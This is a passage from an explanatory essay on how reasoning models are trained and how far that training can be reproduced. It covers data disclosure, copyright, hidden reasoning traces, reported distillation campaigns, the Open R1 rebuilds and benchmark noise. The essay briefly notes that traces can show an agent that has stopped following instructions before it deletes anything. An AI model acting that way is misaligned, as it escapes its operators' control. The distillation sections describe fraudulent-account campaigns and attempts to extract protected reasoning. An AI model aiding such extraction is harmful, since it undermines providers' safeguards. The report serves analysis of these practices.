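None of this evidence comes from studies of reasoning models, and it may be out of date. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, and there is now enough work on reasoning data for Li and colleagues to write a long review of it. A more serious problem is that most of the missing documentation would have to come from companies, whose employees depend less on academic credit than university researchers do. Academic norms can still affect companies. DeepSeek added information about R1's training data after Nature's referees commented on the paper, which suggests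 that some of it was missing only because nobody had asked for it.

### Copyright and contracts

Unlike an algorithm, a dataset often contains other people's work. Naming a source can give its owner grounds to sue, and Wan and colleagues think that copyright cases against several developers discourage companies from disclosing their data. Anthropic settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Reasoning data raises the same issue when the questions come from textbooks or examinations, as some of DeepSeek's did. Several companies also forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so a developer that names the model that generated its data might be admitting to a breach of contract.

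This is probably the best explanation for why companies are vague about their sources and teachers. It doesn't explain why they don't disclose data they obtained lawfully. The press has reported many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers, yet IBM was the only company in the index to disclose its licensed sources. The explanation also doesn't account for missing procedural details, such as DeepSeek's sampling and filtering figures, which would not identify any copyrighted material.

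The law now also pushes developers towards disclosure, through rules such as California's. xAI's challenge to the California law is on appeal before the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in July 2026 in favour of greater transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). The outcome is uncertain. According to PPC Land, the trial judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its compelled-speech argument, but did not think it likely enough to suspend the law.

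### Which version of the claim holds up

Some developers are open about their training data. NVIDIA has released large post-training datasets, as have fully open projects such as Olmo 3. Lambert noted in 2024 that most of Meta's report on Llama 3.1 was about data curation. Some projects document their data better than their reinforcement learning, including OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project for small agent models.

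A good deal of reinforcement learning is also undisclosed. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM released code that lets others train its model. That is 8%, even lower than the average score for data properties. Timbers points out that the GLM-5 report describes filtering tasks by difficulty and changing the difficulty during training, which can produce strong gains, while NVIDIA's and Microsoft's reports give less detail about such choices. Published details can also conflict. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were both trained with a changing sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's attempts are. As Timbers recalls, one report recommends lowering the temperature over the course of training and the other recommends raising it. Without the tasks and the code, an outsider can't tell whether one report is wrong or each schedule suits its own data.

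The largest gap in reinforcement learning is at scale. Feuer says that open-source reinforcement learning software is immature compared with what frontier labs use, and that newer companies sometimes publish weaker versions of their private systems. In his November talk, Lambert shows Microsoft's figures from one day of a production run, in which the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. About 17 such rollouts, run one after another, would fit in an experiment like Liu and colleagues'. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists open environments and scaling laws for reinforcement learning among the subjects researchers have left "vastly underexplored".

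The two categories also overlap, because a developer can use one environment both for reinforcement learning and to collect successful attempts for SFT. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be pretty hard to say how much customers did of each. A company that keeps an environment private therefore withholds information about both uses.

Developers that publish technical reports usually describe the update rule and its main settings well enough for others to implement it, but not how they made the tasks, traces and verifiers in enough detail for others to recreate them. The general method is therefore better documented than the materials prepared for a particular model, some of which are part of reinforcement learning. Fully open projects are exceptions, and NVIDIA is a partial exception. The pattern doesn't apply to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI discloses very little about either the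 method or the materials.

High costs and competition explain the missing environments fairly well, and legal risk explains many of the unnamed sources. The small omissions are harder to explain. DeepSeek could have reported the number of responses it sampled per question in one line, at no cost and with no obvious legal risk. The remaining explanations are that it considered the number competitively valuable or too uninteresting to report, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

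## Protected reasoning traces and where open data comes from

Companies that sell access to reasoning models also keep traces private to stop rivals from training competing models on them, even though customers want to see how a model reached its answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now withhold full traces from customers. People who build open datasets have to use models whose reasoning is still visible, and in 2025 most of those models were Chinese.

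### Why a trace is worth copying

A student model learns almost nothing about how to solve the primes question from the answer, "77", but the trace contains every step. OpenAI calls a trace that it withholds "protected reasoning". In its September 2026 post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the company defines this as the model's internal record for working through a task, and warns that it can reveal information withheld from the final answer.

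Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that a frontier model's responses would be very hard to use for supervised fine-tuning without the reasoning. A model that hides its traces can still supply questions and answers for reinforcement learning.

### Hidden traces and contract terms

OpenAI hid the traces of o1 from the day it released the model in September 2024 and showed users summaries instead. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months later with its reasoning in full view. Google's Gemini also showed its traces for a while, and some prominent early research on reasoning relied on them. Google then hid them too, probably for fear of distillation, as Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

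Companies have recently made the traces much harder to get. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), also describes how this affects legitimate developers. If their software edits or shortens an earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's newer models discard the reasoning that followed and must redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Anthropic introduced its own protections in October and said they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI has not given a comparable figure.

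Companies restricted the use of model outputs by contract before there were reasoning traces to hide. The terms for using GPT or Claude through an API (the interface that lets other software send requests to a model) generally forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing language models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert says the companies largely have not enforced this term. Academics and open-model developers worried about it in 2022 and 2023, but most had stopped by late 2024. Even large companies ignored it. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

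Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that violating these terms is a breach of contract. OpenAI made its terms more specific on 20 November 2026. People who want to build a replacement for its models may not use the models or their outputs to write training data or tasks, grade or rank responses, or select data. The ban applies even to someone who does this for another company and never trains a model. A separate clause forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning. Together, these rules cover almost every step in producing reasoning data.

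Developers can still permit distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) notes that OpenAI offers it as a service to its customers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of adapting a model for the life sciences.

### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi) for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted examples of programming and of agents using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against written criteria, which would let Claude act as a reward model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic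 to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic argues that this matters beyond its own business because a company that copies Claude's abilities is unlikely to copy the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. It also argues that the copying weakens American export controls on advanced chips by giving Chinese companies another way to catch up, and that observers then mistake these companies' fast progress for proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic cites the number of exchanges as evidence, but it has no measurement of how much any of the three companies' models improved.

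The campaign OpenAI described in September was smaller, but it directly targeted hidden reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), it began at a low level on 1 July and reached 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI did not say how many of those attempts succeeded. It shut the campaign down on 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000, and linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot.

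### What students learn from exact traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment on whether hiding the exact traces makes a difference when users can still read summaries. A teacher model similar to GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries and the other on the exact traces. Both students also received a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers.

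| Benchmark and stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. With only about 16,000 tokens, the ranking on ExploitBench was reversed for the students that had gone through reinforcement learning, and the one trained on summaries led by 18.0% to 13.6%, possibly because a student that imitates long traces needs enough tokens to write long traces itself.

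OpenAI bases a safety argument on this experiment. The teacher model did only permitted, defensive work, but its traces helped a student model attack software. OpenAI concludes that a large collection of exact traces can pass on skills that are useful far beyond the original tasks, and that protecting the traces limits the spread of capabilities to models without safeguards.

The experiment supports the claim that exact traces teach more than summaries, at least for this student and with plenty of tokens. It gives less support to the idea that hiding exact traces keeps the ability from spreading. On SEC-bench Pro, a little reinforcement learning raised the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, well above the score of the student trained only on exact traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that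 after reinforcement learning, approximate traces can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden ones. OpenAI plans more tests with other students and training procedures.

The safety argument also supports only part of the policy. OpenAI has a good safety reason to hide traces about software flaws or dangerous biology, but it also hides the reasoning behind school mathematics problems, and commercial interest explains that better.

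### How much the copying helps

Lambert estimated that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the Claude campaigns, compared with 20 billion in the SFT dataset for Olmo 3. He considers that enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. That may slightly underestimate the effect, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 SFT examples for all of R1, but many of the exchanges were for grading and would not have been SFT examples.

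He argues more broadly that distillation matters less than it did. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating attempts, and the model being trained has to generate those itself. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies do not expose in full through their APIs. Distillation is still very useful for starting a model off in a new subject, such as research-level physics, where a developer has no good examples yet. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes synthetic data from frontier models as an excellent starting point for reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese companies' progress.

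These arguments are plausible, but nobody outside the Chinese companies has compared one of their models with a version trained without American outputs. Those making the arguments also have interests in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the American models and support export controls, while Lambert worked on Olmo, which was trained on outputs from both open and closed teacher models.

Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence about who ran the campaigns. Anthropic says it identified them using IP addresses, account metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies. OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons. US security agencies made similar accusations in September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked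 factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Even reliable evidence of who sent a request does not prove what they did with the response. In Latent Space's *Latent.Space x Interconnects x Ahead of AI Substack Live*, Lambert and the researcher Sebastian Raschka discussed why it is hard to tell from API traffic whether a customer intends to train on the responses. A company comparing models for a product may also send thousands of similar prompts. A Reuters review did find Chinese developers training smaller models on outputs from American ones, but how common this is and how much it helps remain uncertain, according to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026).

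### What a crackdown could cost

Lambert accepts that companies should be able to stop people from extracting hidden reasoning, but he would call this jailbreaking or abuse rather than a "distillation attack", because distillation itself is a standard technique that most small developers rely on. The limits of distillation are also unclear. A developer might use GPT to write training data for a small model that converts PDFs to text, run that model on millions of documents, and train a new language model on the result. The new model may or may not count as distilled from GPT, and a badly written law could expose its developer to legal liability.

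By May 2026, a bill on distillation had left a congressional committee, and members of Congress were questioning American companies that build on Chinese models. Lambert mainly fears that new rules will make Chinese open-weight models too risky to use in the United States. Academics and small companies would suffer most, because replacements would take at least six months to develop and many researchers would have moved to closed models by then.

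Hiding traces hurts ordinary customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, points out that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to find out what an automated system did. Traces are not always reliable, but they often give the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, which a summary may omit. Someone who sees that sign can stop the agent before it deletes anything. OpenAI can't easily show traces to customers while hiding them from rivals, because a rival can also be a paying customer.

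### Where open datasets get their traces

*CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a small dataset from researchers at Apple and two American universities, shows how hidden reasoning affects open data. The researchers had GPT-5 write 9,225 problems with answers, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, both had to approve each one. Because OpenAI hides GPT-5's reasoning traces, the researchers had Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, work through every problem to produce them. They used its correct solutions for SFT and kept the problems it got wrong for possible use in reinforcement learning.

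The resulting solutions average about 11,100 words, compared with about 100 in MetaMathQA, an older synthetic dataset. OpenAI's new terms could also affect the other half of this process, because its list includes writing problems and checking answers. The researchers trained a model with only 4 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would consider that an attempt to replace its own models.

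A teacher model's licence matters as well as its visible reasoning. In *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets*, NVIDIA describes making synthetic data with open-source models whose terms permit commercial use. American companies also use data from such models to train their own products. Thinking Machines, for example, pretrained its model Inkling independently but began supervised fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, published by Sequoia Capital, points out that Thinking Machines could legally learn from a Chinese model but could not have used GPT or Claude in the same way.

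If Anthropic's accusations are correct, some of what Western developers learn from Chinese models may have come from American models. The published records of where the data came from can't confirm this, because they only go back to the Chinese teacher model. That also makes it hard to trace any habits that pass from teacher to student along with the skills.

### How one dataset produces the 98% figure

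Voronoi's chart *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (October 2026) groups the rows of 27 widely used open post-training datasets by the nationality of the model that generated them. American models, mostly GPT, produced 82% of the rows in 2023. In 2024, the rows came from a mix of American and European models. In 2025, Chinese models, led by DeepSeek and Qwen, produced 98% of the new rows.

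The last figure depends heavily on one dataset from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Without it, the Chinese share falls to 88%. These two percentages give the dataset's approximate size if we assume that Chinese models generated all of its rows. The rows that Chinese models didn't generate are then 2% of the full total and 12% of what remains without Nemotron. The remainder is therefore one-sixth of the total, and Nemotron is the other five-sixths, or about 83%. Because Voronoi rounded the percentages, Nemotron's true share could be anywhere from about 78% to 88%. It would be higher if some of the Nemotron rows came from other countries' models.

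NVIDIA's datasets are large enough to have this effect. Its Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset has 30 million examples, while OpenThoughts 3, a major open reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts.

Rows are also a poor unit for comparing datasets, because some contain a short instruction and others a long reasoning trace. The totals in Lambert's lecture on synthetic data work out to about 8,300 tokens per prompt for OpenThoughts 3 and about 500 for the Tülu 3 dataset. Voronoi advises readers to treat the bars as order-of-magnitude estimates. In its method note, Voronoi does not list the 27 datasets or their sizes, or explain how it classified a dataset with teachers from several countries.

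Counting datasets avoids both problems, and 9 of the 11 datasets from 2025 (82%) used Chinese teacher models. That is a large majority of a small sample, so the shift is real but less precise and less complete than "98%" implies.

Contract terms alone do not explain the shift from GPT to DeepSeek-R1 as the main teacher model. GPT was the main teacher in 2023, when OpenAI's terms already forbade using its output to train competing models. Developers then wanted its ordinary answers, which OpenAI did not hide. When they began to want reasoning traces, they could get them from R1 but not from GPT. Voronoi calls R1 the default teacher for the open reasoning datasets of 2025.

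Chinese models may also have been chosen because they were good teachers. Lambert says that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. Training on traces can even make a student worse. When Zhu, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 81.6% to 60.5%, while SFT and reinforcement learning on CHIMERA raised it to 86.9%. They suspect that the older problems were too easy for a model that could already reason well. If a teacher has to suit its student this closely, access to GPT's traces might not have changed the choice of teacher as much as the chart suggests.

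The chart ends in 2025, and dataset builders now have more American models to choose from. NVIDIA used gpt-oss-120b for its chip-design data. Reflection's Beam is another possible teacher, but no dataset has yet shown how well smaller models learn from it.

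## What can be reproduced when the data is missing

DeepSeek kept R1's reasoning traces private but released the model's weights, so anyone with enough GPUs could use R1 to generate new ones. Several groups did so within weeks, and some soon reported matching DeepSeek's smaller models. People use "reproduce" for three different tasks, so whether this reproduces DeepSeek's work depends on which one they mean.

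| Task | What an outsider needs | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a released pipeline | Settings, training code, and the developer's own tasks, traces and verifiers, plus the starting model's weights | The published materials do produce the published result |
| Rebuild a result from a description, with new data | Settings, an account of how the developer made the traces and verifiers, and access to a teacher | The description is good enough to follow, and the original examples were not essential |
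| Match a benchmark score by any route | None of the eight items, only a score to aim for | Other methods can reach that score |

None of these tasks requires the record of failed runs. Lin and colleagues propose a training graph in which running a computation already in the graph counts as an attempt at reproduction, whereas a rebuild adds a new path through different data to a different model.

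Together AI reports training DeepCoder-14B with reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems, using 32 H100 GPUs for two and a half weeks. The model scored 60.6% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, matching OpenAI's o3-mini. The result was useful to anyone who wanted a small programming model, but it does not show how OpenAI trained o3-mini.

### Open R1

Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models and datasets, began its Open R1 project about a week after DeepSeek released R1. The plan in the project's code repository, *Open R1*, had three steps. The first was to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models by collecting traces from R1 and training small models on them. The second was to reproduce the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which Hugging Face expected to require large new datasets. The third was to take a base model through several stages of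 training, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

Hugging Face had to create the data for step 1 itself. A February progress report on its *Open R1* (2025) describes using 512 H100s to have R1 solve 400,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek had not said how many responses it sampled per question, so Hugging Face chose its own number, usually two. Hugging Face allowed 16,000 tokens per response because R1 could solve only 75% of the problems in under 8,000.

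An automatic checker found at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems. Llama-3.3-70B, acting as a judge, recovered another 28,000 problems that the checker had rejected, often because of how the answer was written. The resulting dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, has about 220,000 problems, but training on a subset of 94,000 gave better results than training on all of them, probably because many of the other problems were easier. Hugging Face also published its generation scripts and the unfiltered traces, but one reader who ran the same checker could not reproduce some of the labels and asked for the filtering code.

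Hugging Face's traces seem to have cost more to generate than DeepSeek's. Each GPU produced 15 traces an hour at first, and 25 after the team switched software. At those speeds, 800,000 traces take between 32,000 and 53,000 GPU-hours, or $64,000 to $107,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes in its cost estimates. DeepSeek put the cost of its 800,000 SFT examples at about $10,000.

Programming was harder to reproduce because the verifiers were missing too. For its March report, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) collected nearly 100,000 of R1's solutions to Codeforces problems. The site displays only about 500 characters of each test case, so public datasets contain mainly the short, easy tests. The team chose seven problems for which R1's solution had passed every public test and submitted those solutions to Codeforces, which rejected all seven. DeepSeek had generated its own tests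 to deal with this but did not release them.

The team also found that small training choices could have large effects. Packing several traces into one fixed-length block, a common way to save compute, left a model barely able to solve LiveCodeBench problems. Within the range the team tried, each doubling of the learning rate raised the score by almost 10 points. Someone rebuilding a model from a description could easily get either choice wrong and conclude that the data was bad.

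### How close the copies came

Hugging Face trained two general 7-billion-parameter models. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, from February, was trained on the 94,000 mathematics problems. OpenR1-Distill-7B, from May, was trained on Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 verified R1 traces in mathematics, programming and science. The scores below come from Hugging Face's information pages for the two models.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's distilled 7B | OpenR1-Qwen-7B (February) | OpenR1-Distill-7B (May) |
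|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| MATH-500 | 93.5% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.4% | 42.4% | 52.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.4% | Not reported | 39.4% |

The May model is a successful rebuild on three of the four tests, with less than half as many examples as DeepSeek used. It is 4.5 points behind on MATH-500, and that gap is probably real because the test has 500 questions. *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, from a separate group at Bespoke Labs, reports a similar result for a larger model, which came close to DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model with 114,000 examples. DeepSeek's exact traces were therefore not essential for making good small models, as long as R1 was available to generate new ones.

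Step 1 does not test the reinforcement learning that made R1, because it begins with the finished R1. If DeepSeek had trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, as some people suspected, Hugging Face would still have collected the same traces and trained the same small models, with the same scores. Step 1 also doesn't exactly repeat DeepSeek's distillation. Hugging Face used the final R1, while most of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples apparently came from an intermediate model that the company never released.

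Repeating the original reinforcement learning would require DeepSeek's questions and verifiers, and about $202,000 of computing for R1-Zero alone. In March 2025, Hugging Face wrote that it had the main pieces for steps 1 and 2, and planned to use GRPO on larger models to make its own versions of R1-Zero. The project's account lists a collection called "Open R1-Zero Math" alongside Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math*, so this work did begin. But the repository marks only step 1 as complete, on 26 May 2025, and its news list has no later entries.

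DAPO came closer to repeating the reinforcement learning, though on a smaller model. The first attempt, with plain GRPO, fell well short of DeepSeek's score. A modified algorithm then matched it.

### Noise in short tests

AIME has only 30 questions. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, the standard error of its score from a single run is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, each tested once, the standard error is about 13 points. A new model could easily appear to match an old one, or beat it, by luck.

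In its February report, Hugging Face claimed that its model matched DeepSeek's 7B model, based on AIME 2024 scores of 36.7% and 43.3% respectively. Those scores equal 11 and 13 correct answers out of 30, which suggests that each model was tested only once. A reader pointed out in the comments that DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for the same model. Later scores of 47.0% and 51.3% show that the two models were fairly close in mathematics. The February comparison included no science test, so the 10-point gap in science went unnoticed.

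Hugging Face re-tested DeepSeek's distilled models on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, averaging 64 runs for each model. This reduces sampling noise to about 1 point, but it doesn't make 30 questions more representative of mathematics as a whole. The 7B model scored 50.8%, and the largest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 63.0%, compared with the 70.0% DeepSeek had reported for it. Hugging Face thinks such differences are probably due to the number of runs, which DeepSeek gives only as between 4 and 64, depending on the benchmark.

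*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 64 runs for AIME. If it did, that explanation doesn't work, because with 64 runs on each side, the 7-point gap for the largest model is more than four times the standard error of the difference. Something else in the two set-ups probably differed.

### Gains that shrank

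Hochlehnert and colleagues found many possible explanations by testing nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and varying the test conditions one at a time.

| What they varied | Largest change in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, over 20 runs | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens | 8 points |
| Computer cluster, out of five | 8 points |
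| Evaluation software, for two models | 4.5 points |

They describe the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Independent runs of a 30-question test should not have a standard deviation much above 9, so the 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Models trained to follow instructions also did worse without their usual prompt format, and a tight limit on response length cut off answers that might have been right. The original reports on these models and others like them had used from 1 to 64 runs, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7.

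Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models, using the same type of rented cloud machine and the same software for every test. They ran ten seeds for each of the three smallest benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) and three for the others. They gave each model the temperature and top-p that worked best for it, its proper prompt format and, in most cases, up to 32,768 tokens per response. AIME 2025 was a useful check because developers had had less opportunity to tune their models to this newer benchmark.

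Many of the models had started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and received further reinforcement learning. The table shows four of them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the re-test found no statistically significant improvement. FastCuRL's scores rose on the older AIME, but much less on the newer one. Only DeepScaleR had clear gains across the benchmarks.

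Gains from reinforcement learning on base models were more reproducible. Liu and colleagues' 7B model, trained with their corrected version of GRPO, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from 64.3% for its base model. But on AIME 2024 it averaged 28.0% over ten runs, compared with the 43.3% Liu and colleagues had measured in a single run. On AIME 2025 it scored 8.8%, while the base model scored 8.7%.

Supervised fine-tuning on traces from stronger models did consistently well, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that it is a more mature method than reinforcement learning. That conclusion fits these models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The fine-tuned models learned from a much stronger teacher, usually R1, while most of the reinforcement-learning models had already been distilled and had less left to gain. Ten seeds are also too few to rule out an improvement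 of 2 or 3 points. Later work such as ScaleRL found steady gains from much longer reinforcement-learning runs, so the re-test is better evidence against particular claims from early 2025 than against reinforcement learning in general.

### What goes wrong even with a full release

Even if a developer publishes everything, the pipeline may be impossible to rerun a year later, for example because the teacher model has changed. The first version of s1K, a set of 1,000 questions, used reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Google has since hidden those traces, so nobody can collect a similar set in the same way. The s1.1 models used traces from R1 instead. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, but the original weights remain public.

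The same teacher will also give different answers to the same prompt. Most pipelines choose tokens partly at random, and fixing the random seed does not fully remove the variation. GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and workload, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, that small difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the response may then differ too. Publishing the traces avoids the problem for SFT but not for reinforcement learning.

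Software gets out of date quickly. Open R1's instructions call for NVIDIA's CUDA 12.4, the PyTorch 2.6.0 library, and version 0.8.5.post1 of vLLM, the program that runs the models. The page for OpenR1-Distill-7B lists vLLM 0.8.4 instead, along with development versions of two other libraries, whose version numbers may not identify the exact code. To run R1, the team needed a special build of vLLM from a specific web address. If that address stops working, anyone repeating the work will have to find another version that behaves the same way.

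Verifiers also change. Hugging Face fixed several errors in its answer checker while building its mathematics dataset, including some that made it misread lists of answers, so the old and new versions could produce different datasets from the same traces. Open R1's reward for programming tasks can use E2B or Morph, two commercial services that run code safely, and a rerun that relies on either will fail if the company closes or changes its interface. Hochlehnert and colleagues packaged their evaluation software in a container, a file that keeps programs and their settings together. This helps keep the libraries the same, but it doesn't help with outside services or differences between GPUs.

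Finally, many groups can't afford to repeat the work. Training OpenThinker-32B took 2,880 H100-hours, not counting data generation. Testing is also expensive. A single AIME score averaged over 64 runs requires 1,920 responses. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, the project's first progress report, gives R1's average response length as 6,000 tokens, which brings the total to about 11.5 million tokens. Lin and colleagues kept costs down by choosing a narrower task, search reranking, and did most of the work with a handful of GPUs.

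### Whether an exact rerun matters

Exact reruns are arguably less important than these difficulties make them seem. If teams with different questions, code and verifiers all get strong reasoning from similar methods, that is better evidence for the methods than a rerun would be. A rerun can repeat a mistake in the original, such as a test question in the training data, while a team that builds its own dataset might avoid it.

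Several groups have arrived at similar training methods. After R1's release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind o1. Li and colleagues find the same family of methods in reports from companies in China, France and the United States. Small experiments also produced similar results within two weeks of R1's release. In one project, TinyZero, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to check its own work in training that cost less than $30.

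A working recipe is also what most people need. Hugging Face trained OlympicCoder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, on R1's solutions to Codeforces problems. It scored higher than R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. For someone who wants a programming model, OlympicCoder is more useful than an exact copy of one of DeepSeek's distilled models.

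The argument strongly supports the general claim that these methods can produce reasoning models. It gives weaker support to claims about a particular model, such as claims about how much of R1's ability came from reinforcement learning or whether its training data included benchmark questions. An outsider would need DeepSeek's data to check those claims.

The teams were also not fully independent. Most had read DeepSeek's paper, and many trained on R1's traces. All 21 models whose test settings Hochlehnert and colleagues compare descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose pretraining data is not public. In February 2025, Hugging Face noted that nobody had yet got similar gains by applying GRPO to other base models such as Llama 3. Twenty-one successes with Qwen2.5 are therefore weaker evidence for the method than 21 successes across unrelated base models would be.

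## Telling which ingredient caused a result

Attribution means knowing which part of a training process produced a capability or behaviour. Researchers usually establish it with an ablation, but they can only vary the ingredients they have. Anyone who starts from a downloaded model also inherits the effects of its developer's earlier training. Undisclosed data can therefore leave a result unexplained even when the experiment is public. This has happened with the mathematical ability of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and research on Google's Gemini shows how it can happen with a model's behaviour.

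### Better scores from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows how much it gained in 300 training steps.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 points |
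| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. The gain from rewarding wrong answers is a little easier to explain. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

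Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, but random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues then tested two published methods that need few or no correct answers, and found the same split between Qwen and the other models. Someone who tested those methods only on Qwen would have credited them with gains that came largely from the starting model.

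The code and the starting weights for these experiments are public. The missing ingredient is Qwen's pretraining data.

### Habits or memorised answers

Shao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning strengthened a useful behavior the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it can't run the code and has to write the output itself. It gets 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28.0% of its answers without code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

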